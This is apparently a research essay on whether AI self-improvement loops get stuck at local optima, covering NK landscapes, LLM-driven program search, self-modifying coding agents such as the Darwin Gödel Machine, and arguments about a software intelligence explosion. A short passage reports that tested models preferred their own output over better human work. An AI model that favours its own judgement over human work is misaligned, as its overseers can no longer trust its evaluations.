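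White and colleagues also tested larger spaces, allowing each search method 300 architecture evaluations and restarting the hill climber elsewhere whenever it stopped. On two benchmarks, one with 423,000 architectures and the other with about 10^18, hill climbing beat all the more elaborate methods they compared once they reduced the random variation. With the usual variation, it did about as well as Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to predict where to look next. They dispute an earlier paper's conclusion that local optima caused hill climbing's poor performance, because each search in that paper ended at the first optimum and was not restarted.

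The result for the largest space is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can train 10^18 networks, so a statistical model predicts most of their scores from a sample. Averaging several predictions, as White and colleagues did, may smooth away real peaks along with random variation.

These benchmarks also leave out much of what makes architecture design difficult. People chose the available operations and the overall plan of the network in advance, and they probably left out most of the options that would have failed badly. A climber can combine the five operations on the list but can't add new ones. Results on these benchmarks are therefore about refining a known kind of network, and they provide little evidence about how hard it is to move to a different kind.

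The benchmarks also train every network with the same settings. A new architecture might be better than the current one only with a lower learning rate. If the lower rate hurts the current architecture, a developer who changes one thing at a time will reject both changes. The combined landscape could therefore have more than one peak even if there is only one when either the architecture or the training settings are held fixed.

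Some evidence suggests that a network's architecture is harder to search than its training settings. Pushak and Hoos describe a 2020 study by Rodrigues and colleagues that compared three kinds of change to image-recognition networks. Changes to the training settings produced the smoothest landscape, and changes to the architecture produced the most rugged. Pushak and Hoos also describe a 2021 study of another family of networks, which found most of the good architectures close together. That should make them easier to find. Architecture landscapes may therefore vary too much for a single benchmark to represent them.

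### Programs that language models write

A self-improving agent that edits its own scaffold searches a space of programs. Programs have no natural list of neighbours, since one edit can change a single character or the whole program. In recent systems, a language model receives an existing program and proposes a new version, which the system then tests. A program's neighbours are then the versions the model is likely to propose.

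*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps a language model's search for algorithms as a graph. Each point represents a program, and a line joins two programs if the model produced one from the other. The search kept a population of 20 programs and could test up to 2,000 per run. Liu and colleagues ran the search on six tasks and concluded that the landscapes were rugged, with many local optima of similar quality, especially for packing and delivery-route problems.

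The tasks differed greatly in how hard it was to find a good program:

- **Packing and routing:** In most of these tasks, about 80 per cent of the programs scored within the best fifth of the range. Planning deliveries with fixed time windows was harder.
- **Driving a car up a hill:** Most programs did badly and a few did very well, with almost nothing in between.
- **Fitting a formula to bacterial growth:** About 98 per cent of the programs were far from the best one, because even a slight change to a formula often had a large effect.

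On most of the packing and routing tasks, a search that stops at a local optimum may sacrifice little performance, since many programs score about as well. The hill-driving task lacks mediocre programs through which a search could improve gradually, so success depends on the model proposing a large enough improvement in one step.

The map probably exaggerates the number of local optima, because it shows only the neighbours that the search generated, and many programs might have had better neighbours that the model never proposed. In the comparison of six language models, which covered only one of the routing tasks, programs averaged 2.2 to 4.8 links. If scores were random, a program with two neighbours would beat both one time in three, and a program with five would beat them all one time in six. Liu and colleagues also show the optima in pictures without counting them, so their result cannot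 be compared with the exact counts for architectures.

The number of links varied because the models searched differently. DeepSeek-Chat had the fewest, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a broad search that avoided repetition. Qwen-Turbo had the most, suggesting a closer search of each area. Liu and colleagues expect the broader search to be better at escaping local optima and worse at refining a good program. A program can therefore be a local peak for one model while another would easily improve it. This cannot happen in the standard NK model, because every climber has the same neighbours.

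*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the model more thoroughly, with 15 models and eight tasks. For each task, all the models started with the same solutions and followed the same rules for choosing which to keep, and each run produced 300 candidates. Models that solved a task equally well in one attempt often ended with very different results after searching.

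The best searchers made frequent small improvements and narrowed their search around good solutions. Models that kept proposing very different solutions did no better on average. Novelty helped only when the search stayed near solutions that already worked. This is some evidence that a search that takes small steps does not quickly get stuck at a local optimum, at least over 300 attempts, but improvements became rarer as the runs went on.

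The link between frequent improvements and good final results is partly built in, because a run that improves more often will usually finish higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced some of a good searcher's proposals with those of a model that was worse at refining solutions. Performance fell sharply on a packing task and a routing task, but less consistently on improving prompts, the task closest to editing an agent's scaffold. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may search differently.

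A model can also keep a search in one place by repeatedly proposing the same kinds of program. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to change a program 300 times in a row. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language built for the purpose. Because they accepted every valid change, whether or not it was an improvement, any narrowing of the search had to come from the models' proposals.

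The researchers counted the different programs and the different structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as whether the agent turns left or right. The table shows average results for four instructions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and for a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program.

| How the program changes | Different programs | Different structures |
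|---|---|---|
| Model makes "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Model makes "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model restructures the program slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Model makes "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Random replacement | 270 | 143 |

Most of the 50 instructions that Gurkan and colleagues tried led to narrow searches, and the researchers could not easily predict which ones would. The breadth of the search also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. These model comparisons used only one run for each instruction, and a richer programming language might help a model generate more ideas.

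A search that stalls for this reason may not be on a local peak in any useful sense, because better programs may be only a small edit away but the model rarely proposes them. Changing the instruction or the model could restart progress without a temporary drop in performance. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selecting the best programs would also lead a model to propose programs it otherwise rarely does.

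The narrowness they found can be consistent with the success of small, local improvements. Staying close to a good program works until the model has proposed all the better versions nearby. With most instructions, new programs became scarce after 50 to 100 changes.

Researchers know little about how strongly the parts of a program depend on one another. *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (2026) says that earlier work on program search left the interdependence of parts within a single algorithm largely unexplored. Developers could measure some of this interdependence directly in an agent's scaffold. If the scaffold has 20 optional parts, they could test it as it is, then with each part toggled alone, and then with each of the 190 pairs toggled together. Those 211 configurations would show whether any two changes that hurt separately would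 help together. Each configuration would need enough repeated runs to distinguish a real interaction from chance.

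## Whether AI agents that modify AI systems get stuck

Whether a search gets stuck depends on the searcher as well as on the number of local optima in the design space. Since 2025, several research groups have let AI agents rewrite scaffolds, training code and algorithms in a loop. A language model proposes a change, a program tests the changed system, and a rule determines whether the change is kept. A loop that always continues from the best-scoring version so far is a hill climber.

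Suppose such an agent solves half of its test tasks, and the next hundred changes bring no improvement. This plateau could have four causes:

- a local peak, where every single change lowers the score although some combination of changes would raise it;
- a weak proposer, meaning that a helpful single change exists but the language model does not suggest it;
- a noisy or flawed score, which makes the loop discard real improvements or keep false ones;
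- a benchmark near its ceiling, because the remaining tasks are faulty or beyond any version of the system.

A search can get stuck because it has reached a local peak or because its test is faulty. The NK model describes only the local peak. Going back to an older version can get a search off a local peak, but it won't repair a faulty test.

### Autoresearch, a simple hill climber

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. If the prediction improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it reverses it. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 per cent faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*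 gives the training times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 hours after. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each cut the time by about 0.6 per cent.

Some of the 20 changes may have been kept by luck, since training runs vary at random and a useless change will sometimes appear to help. But if all 700 changes had been useless, the loop would have kept only about six, by the same record law that governs long jumps, because each lucky result is harder to beat than the last. The faster training of the larger model is further evidence that much of the gain was real. It also suggests that the changes did not depend closely on model size, which fits the smooth landscapes that other researchers have found for training settings.

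These totals don't show whether the loop was slowing down. If the improvements came evenly, about once every 35 experiments, the agent was still finding them when the run ended. If all 20 came in the first 300 experiments, the 400 failures that followed would suggest that it had run out of helpful single changes to propose. Garry's List reports a much higher rate on a bigger version of the project, with 29 improvements in 276 experiments, but the two sets of experiments involved different models, so they can't be treated as early and late stages of one search.

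### Branching from weaker ancestors

Autoresearch always builds on its best version, so it cannot accept a temporary loss, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test each rewrite on programming tasks instead. A system that relies on tests may get stuck in a local optimum, so they added an archive to prevent this.

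The search starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a simple scaffold for running commands and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
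3. The parent writes this feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The table shows the best results after 80 rounds. SWE-bench consists of software tasks in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

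| Version | How it works | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Branches from any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed proposer | Has an archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

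The poor result without an archive is not strong evidence of a trap, because that version is not a hill climber. It continues from the latest agent even if that agent is much worse than the one before, so a bad edit handicaps every later agent. The greedy version is closer to a hill climber, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The ability to branch from weaker agents therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 27 percentage points by which the full system beat the version without an archive on SWE-bench.

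Keeping the proposer fixed lowered the score by about as much, 11 points. Progress in that version tapered off quickly even though it had an archive. A search can therefore stall because its proposer does not improve, even when it can return to any earlier agent.

Chance also affects these comparisons. The full system solved only four more of the 50 Polyglot tasks than the greedy version. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version's 30 per cent is well outside the full system's usual variation between runs.

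Scores on the 50 tasks overstated the progress. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent instead of 38.0, while the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, almost the same as before. One would expect such a drop after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner is often partly lucky. Some of the discovered features may also have suited those 50 tasks in particular.

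In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat all their predecessors. A strict hill climber would have rejected both agents. This pattern is consistent with crossing a fitness valley, but the drops may have been small enough to be luck. If an agent solves 40 per cent of tasks on average, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of about six percentage points. Even if a drop was real, a different edit might have led to the same design without a drop in performance.

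The archive also contains evidence that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model it is used with. The search produced better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench scaffold a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting scaffold with the same model. The best Polyglot scaffold transferred less well. It had more than doubled the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Gains of about one point suggest that most of what helped o3-mini was of little use to the other models, although Zhang and colleagues count this as successful transfer too.

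### Why a good agent can have poor descendants

The greedy version assumes that the agent with the best score is also the best one to modify. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that favours high scorers, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's score therefore accounted for only about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

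Like the early leaders in Levinthal and Posen's simulation of firms, an agent may score well only because it is near the top of a low hill. However, the correlation between agents' scores and those of their best descendants can be weak even without local peaks. Suppose four agents score 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and each is the parent of the next. The first three all have the 50 per cent agent as their best descendant, so their own scores cannot predict any difference in their best descendants' scores, even though every agent improved on its parent. Noisy scores also weaken the correlation, and an agent that is good at solving test tasks may be bad at editing its own scaffold.

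The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the total number of tasks the clade's members have solved divided by the total they have attempted. Suppose agents A and B each have three offspring, and every agent attempts 60 tasks. A solves 30 and its offspring solve 20 each, so its clade scores 90 out of 240, or 37.5 per cent. B solves 24 but its offspring solve 33 each, so its clade scores 123 out of 240, or about 51 per cent. Choosing between A and B, a greedy search would modify A next, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to modify B.

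To test this measure fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the results most directly connected with the best descendant. When they gave more weight to agents with more test results, the clade scores' correlation with that descendant's quality was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without this weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.87. The unweighted SWE-bench figure is only slightly higher than SICA's 0.44, so clade scores seem to help there mainly when there are many results to pool.

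Wang and colleagues then compared the three systems, with the same starting agent and up to 800 task attempts each.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

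The differences in final scores are small. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also used much less computing time, partly because it can test some agents while modifying others and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

SICA stopped making progress on SWE-bench after 360 attempts because its prompts repeatedly became too long for the language model to process. A chart of its best score would show a plateau from then on, although neither the fitness landscape nor the benchmark caused it.

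In a longer experiment with 8,000 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent on the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. Some of the larger gain may come from fitting the benchmark, but most of the improvement seems to have been general.

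Later systems change other parts of the loop. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine material from different branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent to provide extra feedback before the full test. Combining branches makes larger jumps possible, and the reviewer adds information to the score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on the archive and the choice of parent. Its system gives the proposer comparisons of how several agents handled the same task, so the proposer can identify which features led to different results.

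### AlphaEvolve and mathematical records

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, searches for algorithms instead of better versions of itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways of keeping the population varied. In an island model, several groups of programs evolve separately, which prevents one successful program from taking over every group at once. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores much lower.

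AlphaEvolve was tested on matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the calculation in a neural network. The aim was to multiply two grids of numbers with as few individual multiplications as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 grid sizes, improved on it for 14 and fell short of it for two. For one size, it reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63. For two four-by-four grids of complex numbers, it needed 48, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

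Counting multiplications involves no random error, so noise cannot explain why the earlier records had stood. The 14 improvements prove that those records were not the best possible. Earlier searchers must have been on local peaks or failed to think of the right change. The 38 ties are harder to interpret, because AlphaEvolve and its predecessors may have found the best possible algorithms or may have stopped at the same number of multiplications when fewer were possible. Only a proof that no algorithm can use fewer multiplications would show that the tied records are the best possible.

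These results do not show how much the varied population helped. A different language model might have found the same algorithms by repeatedly altering a single program. The results also come from problems where solutions can be scored quickly and exactly, which is not true of much of AI research.

### Research without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. The questions came from two AI papers that were not yet public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a tabular model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original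 papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. After that they made local corrections but never fundamentally changed their approach.

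The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

This resembles a search that keeps refining a design near a low local peak, but it isn't clear that the agents were on one. They had the money to test other approaches and did not use it. Their early experiments were too weak to show whether an idea was good, so they probably discarded promising directions because of noisy scores. They later learned from the reviews that the papers were inadequate, but did not propose a sufficiently different study. An archive of abandoned ideas would have helped only if the agents had returned to those ideas with better experiments.

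Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence still consists of only two questions and five runs, including two pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much leading AI developers depend on open-ended research rather than hill climbing towards well-defined targets. If developers depend mostly on hill climbing, autoresearch is the more relevant example.

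Tests at the research group Epoch AI suggest that newer models have some of the same weaknesses. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65 per cent on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. If a self-improvement loop relied on the model's own judgement, this preference would be a flaw in the score, and the loop would reject real improvements.

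### A language model on an NK landscape

In all these systems, nobody knows where the local peaks are. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas, 2026) avoids this problem by using NK landscapes with N = 50 and K = 2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a short program that set how many choices a simple optimizer changed at each step. The optimizer picked those choices at random and kept the new configuration unless it scored lower. The language model did not modify itself or propose configurations.

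The model wrote the program after receiving a table of how often changes of each size had helped in earlier searches. At fitness values between 0.4 and 0.5, changing 25 choices at once helped 87 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for changing one. Between 0.68 and 0.72, changing one choice helped 0.2 per cent of the time, while changing two helped 3.3 per cent.

Local peaks produce this pattern because no single change improves on a peak, but some pairs of changes still do. The table probably exaggerates the difference, since some of the earlier searches could change only one choice at a time and so recorded only failures once they reached a peak.

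The next table shows the average fitness that the optimizer reached in 10,000 steps, over 100 runs on each of 15 landscapes.

| Choices changed per step | Best fitness |
|---|---|
| One | 0.704 |
| A random number | 0.726 |
| Always five | 0.726 |
| The number chosen by the model's program | 0.739 |

Local peaks clearly limited the optimizer that changed one choice at a time. It had exact scores, only 50 neighbours to test, and thousands of steps to test them, yet other methods found better configurations on the same landscapes.

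Randomly varying the number of changes achieved 64 per cent of the improvement over single changes, and the language model's program added the rest. The program performed best on every landscape, although the model had written it from data about only one, and it remained best at K = 3 and K = 4. It did worse than simpler methods without the table of earlier results, which gave the model evidence about the landscape.

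Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas also tried a problem with a single valley built into it. The score rises until only two of the 50 choices are wrong, then drops if the optimizer corrects just one of them. It has to correct both at once, which a random change of two choices does one time in 1,225. Two standard methods for adjusting the size of the change failed in all 100 runs because they switched to smaller changes after each failure. The language model's program succeeded in all 100, after an average of 1,342 steps. For this problem, the model had also received a mathematical description.

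Wider valleys were much harder to cross. When the optimizer had to correct three choices at once, the program succeeded within 50,000 steps in 78 per cent of runs. With four, it never succeeded, and even a policy calculated from full knowledge of the problem succeeded in only 16 per cent of runs. There are about 230,000 ways to pick four choices out of 50, so knowing how many to change helps little without knowing which ones. An agent that edits code may have an advantage because it can read what each part does and guess which parts need to change together.

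### Experiments that can separate the causes

For a real AI system, researchers need further tests to find out why a loop has stopped improving.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or flawed score | Retest the best version and some rejected changes on new tasks | A rejected change beats the best version |
| Benchmark near its ceiling | Inspect the unsolved tasks and give them to other systems | The tasks are faulty, or no system can solve them |
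| Weak proposer | Ask another model or a person for single changes to the best version | One of these changes raises the score |
| Local peak | Test combinations of changes that fail separately | A combination helps although each part hurts |

When an agent stops improving, it makes sense to check its scores for noise first, because noise can look like a local peak. Suppose ten versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the self-improvement loop tests each version on 60 tasks. The luckiest will score about 60 per cent. A new version with a true success rate of 55 per cent will beat that score less than one time in five, so the loop will usually reject a real improvement. Retesting the top-scoring version would bring its score back towards 50 per cent. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more testing. If two versions differ by two percentage points, each needs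 about 5,000 independent attempts before the difference is twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces that number.

Either the benchmark or the language model inside the scaffold can limit an agent's score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold scored 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and 59.5 per cent with a newer model, so the benchmark allowed scores above 50 per cent. But 50 per cent could have been close to the best that any scaffold could achieve with the older model. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

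Researchers can test whether the proposer, the model that suggests edits, is weak by replacing it while keeping the stuck version and the scoring unchanged. If the new model quickly finds a helpful edit, the old proposer was weak, perhaps because it kept suggesting the same few kinds of program, as in Gurkan and colleagues' experiments. If several capable models fail, the stuck version is more likely to be at a local peak, though the models may all have missed the same edit.

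An archive lets a search cross valleys, but it also protects the search from broken agents and gives the proposer different code and test logs to work from, so removing it does not test valley crossing alone. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes. The paper's experiments remove the archive in one version and fix this procedure in another, which helps separate the effects of the two. But in the version without an archive, each new agent replaces its predecessor whether or not it is better. A fairer test of hill climbing would keep the predecessor whenever the new agent scored lower.

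Researchers could look for valleys more directly in the archives they already have. Suppose five edits separate an ancestor from a much better descendant, and one of them lowered the score when the agent made it. There are 32 combinations of the five edits, counting none and all, and a program could build and repeatedly test each one that runs. If the edits can be added in some order that never lowers the score, a hill climber could have reached the same design without the loss. If every order includes a loss, a valley crosses every direct route between the two agents, though a detour through other edits might still avoid it. Researchers could start with the two drops in the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

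## Whether more compute and better searchers move the peaks

A configuration is a local peak only on a particular landscape and for a particular set of neighbours. Other people's decisions can change the landscape, and a searcher with more computing power or better ideas can reach more neighbours. Either change can let a stuck search find improvements again. Both have happened in AI since 2012, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better search.

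### When another party's choices matter

Kauffman and Johnsen coupled NK landscapes to study species that evolve together. Each contribution to a species' fitness depends on one of its own choices, K of its other choices, and C choices in each of the other species. With one other species, the table for a single contribution has 2^(K+1+C) entries. The same model could describe a phone maker and a company that writes apps for its phones, since redesigning the phone can change which app features are worth having.

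With one partner, each step by one party redraws on average C of the other's N contributions, so the other party keeps on average 1 − C/N of its lead over a typical configuration. If each party has 24 choices, the other party loses about 4 per cent of that lead at C = 1 and 83 per cent at C = 20. A party on a local peak can therefore end up off it without changing any of its own choices. It may then have new ways to improve, but it usually starts from a lower score.

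The parties stop moving when each is on a local peak given what the others have chosen. Kauffman and Johnsen compare this to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can gain by changing only their own move. In one simulation with C = 1, eight species, each with 24 choices, took turns trying random changes. Average fitness rose quickly and then more slowly, and occasionally a step by one species set off a burst of changes in the others. After about 1,600 rounds, every species had stopped for good.

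As a rough rule, two parties settle quickly if K is larger than C and can keep moving for a very long time if C is larger. Rugged landscapes help them settle because these landscapes have more local peaks. With K at its maximum of 23, one in 25 of a party's configurations is a local peak, so both parties are on peaks in one joint configuration out of 625. With K = 0, each party has only one peak among 16.8 million configurations, and the partner's next step may move it.

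Parties that always took the best available step often cycled through the same positions when K was below C, much as two divisions of a firm can keep undoing each other's work.

At C = 8 and C = 20, fitness was higher once the parties had settled than while they were still moving. At C = 20, a party that was still moving did better with a higher K, and so did its partner, whereas at C = 1 low K was better. Ruggedness can therefore help, because a party that soon gets stuck also stops disrupting its partner, which matters most when the two are tightly coupled.

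An AI agent's scaffold and the language model inside it are coupled in this way, at least in one direction. A scaffold that has stopped improving may start improving again when a developer releases a new model, but part of the gain then comes from the new model.

### When a searcher can make two changes at once

The other way to remove a peak is to enlarge the set of neighbours. On the three-choice landscape, a searcher at 111 scores 0.70, and changing any one choice lowers its score. If it can change up to two choices at once, it can also reach 001, 010 and 100, which score 0.50, 0.43 and 0.83. Changing the second and third choices together takes it to 100, the global peak, so 111 is no longer a local peak.

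With this larger set of neighbours, 100 is the only peak left, so a hill climber reaches it from any starting point. But the searcher now has six of the seven other configurations to test as neighbours, instead of three. Avoiding local peaks by testing nearly every configuration is easy when there are only three choices.

The amount of search required is easier to see on larger landscapes. Adding neighbours can remove peaks but never create them, since a configuration that beats a large set of neighbours also beats any smaller set within it. On a fully random landscape, a configuration with B neighbours is a peak with probability 1/(B + 1). The table applies this formula to a landscape with 20 choices, where the global peak scores about 0.80.

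| Most choices changed per step | Neighbours | Expected peaks | Typical height of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 49,932 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 210 | 4,970 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 776 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6,195 | 169 | 0.73 |

A searcher that can change four choices at once stops about 60 per cent closer to the global peak than one that changes a single choice, but it has about 300 times as many neighbours to test. Extra computing power makes it possible to run more of those tests, while a better searcher needs fewer because it can guess which combinations are worth testing. With 100 choices there are 4,950 pairs, and a searcher that could narrow them down to 50 promising ones would avoid 99 per cent of the tests. If a searcher with more computing power and one with better judgement find the same improvement, the result alone doesn't show which is which.

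Larger steps are less useful when they are random. In Kauffman and Johnsen's simulations with C = 1, species did best when they changed two or four choices per step, and worse when they changed eight or more. At higher C, the best number of changes was generally smaller.

### How the value of a new method depends on scale

In AI, computing power also changes the heights on the landscape. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A new method is ten times more efficient than an old one if it matches the old one's results with a tenth of the computation.

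The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more computation it needed. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Better ways of normalizing signals inside the network and a better optimizer helped most, while the choice among common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9.

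The innovations therefore interact, but the interactions make the gains smaller than expected instead of turning them into losses. This resembles the evidence on training settings, where strong interactions left few or no local peaks. The sample of innovations is biased, however, because researchers adopted methods that worked one after another, so it is less likely to include combinations that would have required a temporary loss.

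Small gains at a small scale could not explain a factor of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that all the innovations together gave a gain of a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from two changes whose value grows with scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data.

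An advantage grows with scale when the loss of the new method falls faster as computation increases. Suppose that, above some minimum that neither method can beat, the old method's loss falls as C^(−p) and the new one's as C^(−q), where C is now the amount of computation and q is larger than p. The efficiency gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the advantage scales as compute to the power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.2.

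If a method with this exponent were only half as efficient as the established method in a small test, it would match it once the budget was about seven times larger and surpass it beyond that. A self-improvement loop that trains each candidate for a few minutes, as autoresearch does, would reject the new method and might appear to be on a local peak. Testing at a larger scale would show that the peak was an artefact of the small budget. Gundlach and colleagues consider it possible that such methods exist, and they warn that limits on computing power would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

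Scale can also make a search appear to be making progress when it has found nothing new. Suppose developers had no new ideas and just kept building bigger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their measured algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

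Gundlach and colleagues describe the history as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This pattern resembles hill climbing with occasional long jumps, though the evidence for it is thin. The largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also note that better settings might have narrowed the gap between old and new methods. For example, researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimizer, was unsuitable for Transformers, until later work found that it was only very slightly worse with the right settings.

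Their experiments also left out changes to the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training methods with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget they tested, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. They measured success on fairly easy question-answering tests, and their budget was far below that of a leading model. If the result holds at larger scales, much of the progress came from changing the data, which a search over architectures treats as fixed.

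### Can better methods take off without more compute?

Scale-dependent methods are a problem for the idea that AI could improve its own software explosively with a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, automated researchers might invent far better algorithms but have to wait for the hardware needed to use them.

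Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small. Many models of a software intelligence explosion depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In these models, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates of r based on past data are too high because developers were also buying more computing power, which made their newer algorithms look better.

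In Davidson's invented example, a company triples its training budget in a year, and last year's algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the new budget to match the new model. At last year's budget, the new algorithms would have shown a gain of 2.5 times instead. Davidson argues that companies probably compare algorithms only months apart, so growth in computing power inflates the figure only a little. Even so, using 2.5 in place of 3.3 lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would stay well above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to about 0.9.

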